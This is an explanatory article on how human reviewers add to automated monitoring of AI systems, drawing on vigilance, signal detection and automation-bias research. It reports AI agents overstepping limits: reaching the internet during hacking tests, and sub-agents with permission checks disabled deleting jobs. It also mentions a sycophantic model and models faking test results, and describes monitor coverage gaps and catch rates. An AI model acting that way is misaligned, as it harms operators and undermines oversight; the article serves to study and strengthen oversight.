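# What Kinds of Human Attention Catch Anomalies That Automated Review Misses

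## What a human reviewer can add to automated review

Automated review is the use of software to check an AI system's work. That work may be an answer to a customer, a change to a program, or a long series of actions by an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Companies that train and run these systems get far more of this work than their staff could read, so they pass it through an automated review pipeline of tests, classifiers (models that sort cases into categories such as harmful and harmless), AI monitors and live experiments on users. People also review work at several points in the pipeline, mainly to catch anomalies that the software misses. An anomaly is something wrong or unexpected that matters, whether or not anyone wrote a check for it in advance.

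How much human reviewers catch depends on which cases reach them and what they are doing when the cases arrive. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people detect rare events in settings such as air traffic control and factory inspection. Much less has been published about people who review AI output.

### Where people sit in the pipeline

Before OpenAI releases a model, its own experts spend a good deal of time talking with it to catch problems that automated tests might miss. The company called these sessions "vibe checks" when it described its release process in May 2025. It also runs each candidate model through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. The research newsletter Interconnects also lists safety evaluations in high-risk domains and A/B testing, in which a small group of real users gets the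 new version while the company measures how long they stay and how often they press thumbs up or thumbs down. The newsletter estimates that a release produces hundreds of signals in all.

A person may have to approve an agent's actions one at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that after enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem it calls approval fatigue. In August 2026 the company handed these decisions to a classifier by default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier had matched or outperformed human approval in internal attack exercises, outside penetration tests and an analysis of real sessions. Code review is a slower form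 of approval, in which an engineer reads a proposed change before it enters a shared codebase.

Reviewing an agent's work after it has finished is a different job. Anthropic described its process in a February 2026 risk report. For more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor checked at least a tenth of Claude Code's edits and commands, and it flagged about 10,000 cases a week. A second model removed common false positives, and a tool summarised the remaining transcripts (full records of the instructions an AI system received and everything it wrote and did in one session). Each week, a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its internal coding agents. Its monitor runs after a session ends and examines both the agent's tool use and its internal reasoning before sending suspicious cases to people, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI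 monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*.

The volumes have grown since. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate that Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 of its 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and that people read about 50 transcripts. They infer from OpenAI's own figures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions go to a person for review.

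In an audit, someone goes back over records that the pipeline has already passed. Anthropic began one on July 23, 2026, on transcripts of tests of its models' hacking ability, and stopped all such tests the same day after finding cases where Claude might have reached the open internet. The earliest incidents dated from April. The search grew to cover 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and only software can get through that many. Audits therefore vary a lot in how much of the reading people do.

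People whose job isn't to review AI systems sometimes notice problems in daily use that no monitor covers. Anthropic's employees report odd behaviour through a thumbs-down button and internal chat channels, most readily in the first few days with a new model, and outside users write emails or post on social media. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, recounts how an employee whose AI use nobody logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents with the permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company learned of the unmonitored agents from the missing jobs.

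### Anomalies with a check and anomalies without one

The pipeline can miss an anomaly even when someone has written a check for it. Sometimes the check is imperfect. In an early trial on 187 artificial attack transcripts, Anthropic's supervisor caught 91% and passed about 17. Sometimes the check does not run. ai.rud.is lists monitoring rates from full coverage of some agent traffic down to 0.2% for one category and 0.02% for the remainder. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the 0.2% category. A check can also be off without anyone knowing. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from the outside firms that supply Anthropic with human feedback ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The setting that disabled them also stopped their flags from being logged, so no trace reached a reviewer.

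Other anomalies have no automated check. In spring 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company admitting that it had no deployment evaluation tracking sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while. Expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off". Even when people have foreseen a problem, software has nothing to compare the output with until somebody writes a test for it.

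This distinction affects where to spend human time. If a check exists but works badly, improving it or widening its coverage will often be cheaper than adding readers. Where there is no check, a person (or another AI model asked a broad enough question) has to notice the anomaly first. The 91% figure does not cover this second group because it comes from attacks that researchers had already thought of, and nobody can compute a catch rate for anomalies that have not been described.

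Once someone discovers an anomaly that automated review missed, developers can add a permanent automated check for it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company built after the summer's incidents. It recognises when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

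### Hits, misses and the threshold for saying yes

Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe how any person or device sorts cases into normal and abnormal. Flagging an anomaly is a hit, and passing it as normal is a miss. Flagging a normal case is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection.

Two separate things determine how often each outcome occurs. One is discriminability, or how different anomalies look from normal cases to this particular reviewer. The other is the threshold, or how suspicious a case must look before the reviewer says yes. The theory supposes that every case gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion, and that the degrees form two overlapping bell curves, one for normal cases and one, further to the right, for anomalies. In the simplest version, where both curves have the same width, the distance between their peaks in standard deviations is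 the usual measure of discriminability, d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve.

A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a threshold halfway between the peaks catches 84% of anomalies and raises a false alarm on 16% of normal cases. If the threshold moves up by one standard deviation, the hit rate falls to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 2.3%, although the reviewer's ability to tell the cases apart has not changed. So a reviewer who misses anomalies because they look normal needs more knowledge or better information, while one who misses them because of a strict threshold needs a reason to flag cases on weaker evidence.

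Strict thresholds are hard to avoid when anomalies are rare. If prevalence, the share of cases that contain an anomaly, is 100 in a million, even the stricter reviewer above would produce nearly 23,000 false alarms for 50 hits. Companies therefore filter their monitors' alerts, but a filter can discard real anomalies along with the false alarms.

### Counting what a reviewer adds

Signal detection theory takes for granted that the case is in front of the reviewer. In an AI pipeline it usually isn't, and a recognised problem can still go nowhere. A measure of what a human role contributes has to include both facts:

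extra anomalies caught = pipeline misses × exposure × conditional catch rate × follow-through

Pipeline misses are anomalies that automated review ends up marking as normal, including any that a first monitor flagged but a later filter dropped. Exposure is the share of those misses that the human reviewer sees. The conditional catch rate is the chance that a reviewer who sees a miss recognises it as an anomaly. Follow-through is the chance that, after recognising an anomaly, the reviewer reports it and the organisation understands the report and acts on it.

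Because the terms multiply, a value near zero in any of the last three brings the whole product close to zero. A role with such a value is a nominal role, which exists on paper but adds almost no detection. The formula leaves out speed, which can matter as much as detection. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the run.

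Companies tend to describe reviewers by their accuracy rather than by their conditional catch rate, which is the share of the pipeline's missed anomalies that a reviewer catches. Accuracy over all cases is almost meaningless when anomalies are rare. If a million records contain 100 anomalies, someone who calls every record normal is right 99.99% of the time. The hit rate over all anomalies is more informative, but it can mislead just as badly. Suppose the pipeline catches 90 of the 100 anomalies, and a reviewer given all 100 would also catch 90. If they are the same 90, the reviewer adds nothing, and the conditional catch rate is 0. If the reviewer catches all ten that the pipeline misses, the two together catch everything, and the conditional catch rate is 1. The reviewer's hit rate is 90% in both cases. A reviewer who catches only 30 of the 100 would add more than one who catches the same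 90 as the pipeline, provided that some of the 30 are anomalies the pipeline misses.

In practice, human reviewers and automated monitors are quite likely to miss some of the same anomalies. For instance, an agent's plausible summary of its own work may make an anomaly look ordinary to both a monitor and a tired engineer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every session that employees had independently flagged, so the employees' reports identified no sessions that the monitor had missed. The monitor may be very good, or employees may notice only blatant cases.

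Nobody outside the companies can currently apply the formula to a real pipeline. Pistillo and colleagues note that outside testers have planted flaws in agent transcripts to measure what the monitors miss, but no one has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. They propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both. This would be an improvement, but a single combined figure cannot separate the reviewers' contribution from the monitors'. To isolate the conditional catch rate, the company would have to give reviewers cases that the software has already passed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such agents, makes a related recommendation to sample both flagged and unflagged cases after deployment and record which failures remain invisible after every automated test has passed.

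### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. A million records contain 100 anomalies. The pipeline flags 90 and misses 10. Anyone who sees a missed anomaly has a 0.7 chance of recognising it, and a recognised anomaly has a 0.9 chance of being followed up.

| What the reviewer reads | Exposure | Expected extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| Only the flagged items | 0 | 0 |
| A random 1% of the rest | 0.01 | 0.063 |
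| A chosen 1% that contains a tenth of the misses | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| All of the rest | 1 | 6.3 |

The reviewer of flagged items may still do useful work, since someone has to clear the false alarms and make sure that the 90 real problems get fixed. But even a skilled and careful reviewer can't find any of the ten problems that the automated review missed, because the reviewer sees only what was flagged.

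Reading a random 1% means reading about 10,000 records. At a minute each, that is roughly a month of full-time work, and the company should expect about one extra catch for every sixteen such months. The third row shows that a reader with some idea of where the software is weak can expect ten times as many extra catches from the same month of work. This is possible because exposure is a share of the misses, and it equals the share of records read only if the reader picks at random.

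The last row is too optimistic because it uses a constant catch rate of 0.7 through a million records, but people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

### Finding a kind of anomaly once

An expected 0.063 catches is a reason to give up on random reading if each anomaly is a separate disaster, such as one leaked password or one sabotaged experiment. In those cases the number of individual catches matters, and a 1% sample misses nearly all of the anomalies.

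Many anomalies, however, are instances of a kind. A model that has learned to fake test results will do so again and again. In that case the company needs to find the behaviour once, after which someone can write a check for it and run the check over everything. The chance that the reader of a random 1% catches any given instance is 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.0063. For a kind of anomaly that the pipeline misses n times, the chance of at least one catch is

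1 − (1 − 0.0063)ⁿ

The reader's chance of catching at least one instance is about 6% with 10 instances, passes one half at 110, and reaches 99.8% at 1,000. The reader would still expect to catch only about six of the thousand, but that would be more than enough to reveal the anomaly.

This calculation assumes that the instances are independent, which is optimistic. A reader who fails to see what is wrong with the first example of some behaviour will probably miss it in the next one too. Suppose the 0.7 means that readers always recognise 70% of kinds of behaviour and never recognise the other 30%. The chance of discovery then levels off at about 70%, however often the behaviour recurs. More reading by the same person would not raise it, although a second reader with a different background might. Clustering causes a similar problem. If a thousand instances all come from one unmonitored cluster,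 a sample of other traffic will contain none of them.

### Six kinds of attention

Exposure, catch rate and follow-through all depend on what the person is doing when the anomaly appears. Six kinds of attention cover most of what people do in and around AI pipelines.

In watching, a person waits for a known kind of event in a stream whose pace they don't control, such as a live feed of agent actions. In checking, the person has a particular case and a machine's judgement on it, and must accept or overrule that judgement. In searching, the person goes through a record for a named target, such as leaked credentials, with no prior verdict. In open-ended reading, the person has neither a target nor a verdict. They read raw transcripts to find out what is going on in them, and anything strange counts as a finding.

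People who watch, check, search or read in this way know that they are reviewing. Incidental noticing happens to people who are busy with something else, as when Anthropic's staff learned of the unmonitored agents because jobs had disappeared. An expert hunch can arise during any of these activities. The person senses a problem before being able to say what it is, like the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off but had no measurement to support the feeling.

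## Watching a stream for rare events

Psychologists have studied watching longer than any other kind of attention, and they call the ability it requires vigilance. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) define it as the ability to monitor one's surroundings and detect rare but important events.

Two effects make watchers miss events, and most watching jobs produce both. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection the longer someone watches, so researchers measure it by comparing the start of a session with the end. A rest break may help if the watcher is tired. The low-prevalence effect is caused by the rarity of the targets, so it doesn't depend on a long session, and a rest break doesn't remove its cause.

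*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun. Participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for rows in which one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36% across conditions. When these targets were more common, people caught a larger share of them and also raised more false alarms. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall as the session went on, but participants' ability to tell targets from other rows (d′) did not.

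### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of the job. Observers watched a hand move round a blank clock face in regular steps and had to respond when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

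He also tried to prevent the decline. According to Klein and Feltmate, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour rest or feedback on the observers' performance reduced or removed it. Urging the observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers adopt a stricter threshold as time passes. In the same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a different clock task, found a fall in d′. A third possibility is that the watcher stops attending for a while. Someone who daydreams for ten seconds produces no hits and no false alarms, which in the overall figures looks like a mixture of a stricter threshold and a lower d′. Newer studies try to separate the three by varying the signal's strength, because a person who isn't attending will miss even an obvious signal. Hemmerich and colleagues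 report that one such study found all three changes, while later ones reliably found only stricter thresholds and more lapses. If that holds up, a watcher two hours into a shift can still tell a target from a non-target when attending to it.

### Overload and underload

Under overload theories, the decrement occurs because watching uses up some limited mental resource faster than the watcher can restore it. More demanding tasks should then produce steeper declines, and they often do. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which performance fell significantly when watchers had to hold both spatial and verbal information in memory rather than just one kind.

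According to underload theories, watching is too dull to hold people's attention. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, a study of electrical brain stimulation, cites evidence that people who report more mindlessness do worse when targets are infrequent. Early versions of the theory treated the decrement as a loss of arousal. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that they could not explain why people find watching tiring and stressful. Later versions, based on mind wandering, explain this better.

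In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested whether vigilance declines because of exhaustion or a change of priorities. They showed 595 students a series of 450 characters, each for 40 milliseconds, and asked them to press a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. One character in six was a zero. The students paused for ten seconds after every 90 characters. During the pause, half saw an accuracy score for the last block and the other half saw only a countdown.

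d′ fell by 0.17 per block without the score but by only 0.03 with it, which was barely distinguishable from no change. An exhaustion theory can explain why feedback makes people try harder throughout, but not why it stops the decline, since both groups had the same amount of rest. The students seem to have had the capacity throughout but to have devoted less of it to the task when they had no score to look forward to. But the task lasted only nine minutes, so the result may have little bearing on a night shift. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory yet accounts for the decline in vigilance.

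### A million mammograms

Regulators have used the laboratory findings to set break schedules, for example for airport baggage screeners. There is much less evidence from real work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) counted 608 papers on the vigilance decrement in a medical database and found only four studies that had looked for it in people doing their actual jobs.

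Their own study used screening records for 1,069,566 women at 46 English centres. The 360 readers, radiologists and other qualified specialists, examined each woman's breast X-rays and decided whether to recall her for further tests. The researchers counted how many women's X-rays a reader had examined since their last break of at least 20 minutes, and compared performance early and late in the run, up to the 200th woman. Reaching the 200th took most readers more than two hours.

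Cancer detection did not drop measurably. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, mostly because readers recalled fewer healthy women. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that difference would mean 28,400 fewer recalls. Readers also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55.

The data came from a trial in which, for half of the sessions, two readers read the same women's cases in opposite orders. Recall rates fell as sessions went on in both orders, which rules out most explanations based on the women, such as the later cases being easier. The fall also appeared when the researchers compared only sessions of a given minimum length, so it wasn't due to fast readers choosing long sessions.

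The conditions differed from Mackworth's in several ways. An X-ray stays on the screen until the reader has decided, whereas a double jump of the clock hand is over in a moment. The readers chose when to take breaks. They examined at least 5,000 women's X-rays a year, and they knew that a miss could lead to a woman's death. Because these conditions occurred together, the study can't show which mattered most. For some separate evidence on pace, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, whose detection held up fairly well at low and medium workloads but declined over time when bags came quickly. Free choice of breaks may also hide some fatigue, since a reader who feels tired can stop before performance suffers. The English data show that experts who control their own work don't get measurably worse, but they don't show that those experts could keep going indefinitely.

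*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) reports less reassuring, though possibly biased, results from 2.9 million Norwegian readings by 148 radiologists. Between the 10th and the 200th case in a batch, estimated sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) fell from 88.6% to 84.8%, while specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) rose from 94.8% to 96.2%. A cancer counted as missed only if the other radiologist reading the case caught it, so the figures leave out cancers that both overlooked. Nobody had reversed the reading order, and suspicious cases sometimes went to the front of the batch. Backmann and colleagues excluded the first three positions to reduce the resulting bias, but some may remain.

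The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimate that the odds of detecting a cancer are multiplied by 0.998 for every five extra women. Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall of about 8%, with a margin of error from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. In Norway, the number of cancers detected fell by 10% over a similar stretch, from 4.0 to 3.6 per thousand readings. A similarly small loss could be present in England too.

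More importantly, the Norwegian radiologists seem to have stayed attentive but wanted stronger evidence before reporting a cancer. The d′ calculated from their figures is 2.83 at the 10th case and 2.80 at the 200th, which means they could tell cancers from healthy tissue about equally well throughout. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour the same explanation for England. Readers there may start out so cautious that they recall women with very faint signs, few of whom have cancer. A stricter threshold would then mostly spare these women from recall.

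These two results may not apply to other kinds of reading. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a training study, found that overall accuracy tended to worsen when readers examined more than 50 scans in a batch. Each scan involves more images than a mammogram.

### What rarity does

The low-prevalence effect became a research topic after a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. When the target appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%, they missed it 30% of the time instead of 7%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists later studies that found the same effect with road hazards, baggage X-rays and mammograms, and among medical professionals at work.

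If d′ stays the same, going from 7% to 30% missed means that the threshold has moved up by almost one standard deviation. This is not necessarily irrational. Signal detection theory gives a rule for keeping the total cost of errors as low as possible. The reviewer should flag a case when its degree of suspicion is more likely to come from an anomaly than from a normal case by at least this factor:

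((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the prevalence. If both errors cost the same, the factor is 1 at 50% prevalence and 99 at 1%. Take the reviewer from the previous section, with a d′ of 2, who catches 84% of anomalies at a prevalence of 50%. At 1%, the same reviewer would make the fewest errors by catching only about 10% of them. At one in 10,000 the figure is about 0.02%, so the reviewer would almost never flag anything. People don't shift as far as this. But a watcher who is trying to be right as often as possible will let nearly every rare anomaly through, and an employer who minds misses much more than false alarms has to make that clear in some way that the watcher will act on.

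### Three explanations

The standard account of the low-prevalence effect is that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they call something a target and spend less time looking before they decide there isn't one. A rival explanation from 2026 is that their minds wander.

A stricter threshold has the broadest support. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Thresholds were 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, a very large effect for psychology, while d′ showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results, a common sign that weaker findings went unpublished. Usable data were also available for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. The direction of the shift is much less doubtful, and Caruso and colleagues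 expect almost any new study to find a stricter threshold.

A stricter threshold in these calculations is partly a description of how people respond, though, because someone who stops looking too soon will also report fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. Eye tracking can distinguish stopping early from applying a stricter threshold. In an earlier study by Peltier and Becker, with targets in 10% of displays, people had never looked directly at the target in 76% of their misses, which suggests they stopped early.

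A person watching a continuous stream can't end the search early, because the next item arrives whatever they do. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, used such a stream to test whether giving up early explains why people miss rare targets. For 24 minutes, participants watched letter-like shapes drift across a screen and pressed a key whenever they spotted the target. A target was present in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods, which participants could not tell apart. They caught about 43% of targets in the more frequent condition and 37% in the rarer one. A comparison group who searched still images showed a prevalence effect of about the same size. The six-point difference is modest, but giving up on a display can't explain it. The researchers suggest that rarity also raises a third threshold,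 how closely something must resemble the target before it attracts attention at all.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence on mind wandering. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls, with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays. After one in four displays, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and their minds wandered more when targets were rare. In most of the statistical comparisons, once a model included mind wandering, adding how often targets appeared did little to improve its predictions of accuracy.

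Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering is the whole cause, with good reason. The best models performed only slightly better than the others. The researchers assigned prevalence at random but could not assign mind wandering, so something else might have caused both the drifting thoughts and the misses. Also, when targets are rare, people raise fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that nothing is there, but in this experiment people whose minds had wandered raised more false alarms and took longer to decide. Mind wandering can therefore account for some of the extra misses, but a stricter threshold and a shorter search better explain the changes in false alarms and decision time.

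All three most likely contribute, in proportions that depend on the job. Stricter thresholds and wandering thoughts probably matter most for someone watching a live stream. Giving up early is more of a risk for someone who decides when to move on to the next record.

### What reduces the misses

Many of the obvious remedies have failed in the laboratory. Showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at made no difference, and neither did splitting the display in two or forcing people to wait before answering. Having two people search the same display helped in some experiments but not in others.

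Making targets less rare has helped people catch them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added extra displays with known targets, called probes, to a search task. In their basic design, students searched 250 displays, 25 of which contained a target. In one condition, the researchers scattered 50 probes among these displays, and the screen showed where the target had been after each probe. Students caught more of the real targets when probes were present, and false alarms stayed below about 2%.

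However, the benefit was limited to the kind of target the probes contained. In another of the experiments, students searched for two targets, a T and an O. When all of the probes contained one letter, detection of that letter improved more than in any other condition, but detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking suggested that this was because probes drew people's gaze towards shapes resembling the probed letter without making them look at more of the display. The probes were also numerous, with 50 added to 25 real targets, which raised the prevalence from 10% to 25%.

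Kunar and colleagues tried to change people's motivation instead. Their participants, who had no medical training, searched either letters or mammograms for targets that were present 4% of the time. Some received false feedback, such as being told that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. Others signed a pledge to do their best, or read a passage about how many lives screening saves. In the table, d is the difference between the treated and comparison groups in standard deviations, and 0.8 or more is conventionally considered large.

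| Remedy | Task | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (Becker and colleagues, 81 students) | Letters | Hit rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4% | No change |
| False feedback about misses | Mammograms | Fell (d = 1.63) | Rose (d = 1.29) |
| False feedback about misses and false alarms | Mammograms | No reliable change | Rose (d = 1.03) |
| Signed pledge | Letters | Fell (d = 0.79) | No reliable change |
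| Signed pledge | Mammograms | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Passage on the medical stakes | Mammograms | Fell (d = 0.87) | No reliable change |

The false feedback worked by lowering people's threshold for reporting, so they caught more targets but also raised more false alarms. The passage on medical stakes looks better, since it reduced misses with no visible rise in false alarms. But each group had only 20 people, and large effects in studies of that size often shrink when the study is repeated. Mackworth urged his observers on and saw no improvement. It's also hard to believe that a talk about the importance of the work would still have an effect in the sixth month.

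Feedback can help or hurt, depending on when it comes. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every case whether they were right increased the threshold shift by almost a full standard deviation. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Robison and colleagues gave their students a summary score every minute and a half, which kept performance steady over time. The two results concern different effects, and evidence on how summaries affect the threshold is thin, since it all comes from one publication. Still, a periodic score seems safer than feedback after every case.

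### The safety operator in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel and take over if the software made a mistake. Her job was almost entirely watching. The car did the driving, mistakes that mattered were rare, and she could not slow down the stream of events or look at it again.

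The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Vasquez spent about a third of the trip looking down and looked up again roughly a second before the collision. The Board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's distraction by a phone. It also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked its recordings of operators.

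The case fits the theories in which watchers gradually shift their attention to something more rewarding. It is not a clear example of the vigilance decrement, because looking at a phone is a choice. Long experience with a car that drives well also encourages people to trust it, which is a separate problem. In the formula for extra catches, the operator's exposure was complete, because everything the software got wrong happened on the road ahead. The weak factor was the conditional catch rate, because someone who looks away a third of the time can easily miss a hazard that lasts a few seconds.

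### Watching AI agents that rarely fail

Watching a live feed of an AI agent's actions is much closer to watching Mackworth's clock than to breast screening. The agent sets the pace, suspicious commands scroll out of view, and the watcher seldom learns about a miss. Based on the laboratory results, detection should drop noticeably within the first half hour, mainly because the watcher's attention lapses and the watcher needs stronger evidence before reporting something. Watching several agents at once should make this worse, because the decline among baggage screeners appeared when bags came quickly.

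Rarity is probably the bigger problem. In the previous section's worked example, a person watching only what the pipeline had passed would see one anomaly in about 100,000 records. At a minute per record, that is one every ten months of full-time work. Most low-prevalence experiments used rates of 2% to 5%, so nobody knows how many anomalies people would miss at a rate thousands of times lower. Caruso and colleagues found that larger drops in prevalence go with larger shifts in the threshold, and there is no obvious reason for this to reverse at much lower rates.

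Planted failures could keep such a watcher alert, but they would mostly improve detection of failures that resemble the planted ones. If a company knows a failure well enough to plant it, it can usually write an automated check for it. The T-and-O experiment gives little reason to expect planted failures to help with anomalies that nobody has described. But it used very simple shapes, and Becker and colleagues think varied examples from a broad category, such as weapons, might help people find other members of that category.

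The mammography results suggest that when nothing has to be stopped within seconds, a company would do better to record the agent's session and have an experienced person read it afterwards, at their own pace and with breaks when they choose. The reader's performance should then hold up for an hour or two, although they will still need strong evidence before flagging anything and may close dull records too early. Software that picks out the more suspicious sessions would reduce both problems, because anomalies would be less rare in what the person reads.

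Some actions, such as deleting a database or sending money, can't be left for later review. A live watcher is a weak safeguard against them, because the watcher has to notice the right moment unprompted. It is safer for the system to stop and ask a person first, though that person is then checking a proposed action instead of watching a stream.

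## Checking a judgement the machine has already made

A person who approves an agent's command or clears a flagged transcript starts from a machine's judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's judgement, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Automation complacency is checking a machine less often or less carefully than its reliability justifies, usually because it has worked well so far and the person has other tasks to do. Complacency often leads to automation bias, because people who check less carefully are more likely to accept what the machine decided.

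The resulting mistakes come in two types. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong prompt, such as a false fire alarm. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Errors of omission matter most to a company that wants people to catch what its software misses. The software doesn't prompt anyone about an anomaly it has missed, so a reviewer has to find it unaided. Errors of commission can block work and trigger needless investigations, but avoiding them doesn't uncover missed anomalies. Some systems also display an explicit all-clear, such as a green tick beside a passed test. A reviewer who accepts a mistaken tick has technically followed a wrong prompt, but the effect is the same as an error of omission because the anomaly gets through.

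### Pilots and their instruments

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues ran the early experiments in flight simulators in the 1990s. In a 1998 study, airline pilots flew a simulated airliner whose automation sometimes failed without warning, for instance by not carrying out a change of course. The pilots missed more than half of these failures, although their displays showed what had happened. When a false message reported an engine fire, almost all of them shut the engine down, even though the other engine instruments looked normal. Many later remembered seeing further signs of fire that had never appeared.

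A simpler simulation, published in 1999, measured how much the automation itself contributed. Eighty students monitored gauges that they knew were always right. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

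In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and argued that both depend on how people distribute their attention. Complacency appears mainly when people have to check the machine while doing other tasks. They shift their attention to the tasks that seem to need it, which is sensible up to a point. Each time the machine is right, or seems to be, they have less reason to check it. As they check less, they also discover fewer of its failures, so their confidence keeps growing. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts and beginners are both susceptible, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent the problem.

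On this account, people may fail to look at the evidence, or they may look at it without taking it in. The difference matters when designing a review process, because software can record whether a reviewer opened a file but not whether the reviewer thought about it.

### A wrong mark beside the right answer

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether professionals would correct a machine's mistake when the right answer was easy to work out. The researchers recruited 1,339 teachers across Greece and showed each one a piece of student work in the teacher's subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. The suggested mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient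 version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2.

A list on the page labelled each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could get the fair mark by counting, without assessing the answers themselves. The outcome measure was the difference between the fair mark and the teacher's final mark. A teacher who left the mark of 5 unchanged was off by 3 points.

| Suggested mark | Average error, human label | Average error, AI label | Adjusted effect of the AI label |
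|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (95% interval −0.63 to 0.41) |

The AI label made the error 22% larger when the mark was too harsh and made no reliable difference when it was too lenient. The 22% is adjusted for the teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics, while the raw averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. The estimate for lenient marks is imprecise, and its interval includes an increase as large as the one for harsh marks. But a combined analysis found a significant difference between the harsh and lenient versions, which makes it less likely that the contrast is due to chance.

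The label probably had a smaller effect than the wrong mark itself. Teachers who believed that a colleague had given the harsh mark still gave marks that were, on average, almost halfway from the fair mark to the wrong one. The study had no group without a suggested mark, so some of this may reflect teachers' own ideas about grading. Several wrote that they take illness or family circumstances into account, and many teachers would hesitate to give anyone a 2. Still, reviewers may be pulled towards any earlier verdict they see, whether it came from a person or a machine.

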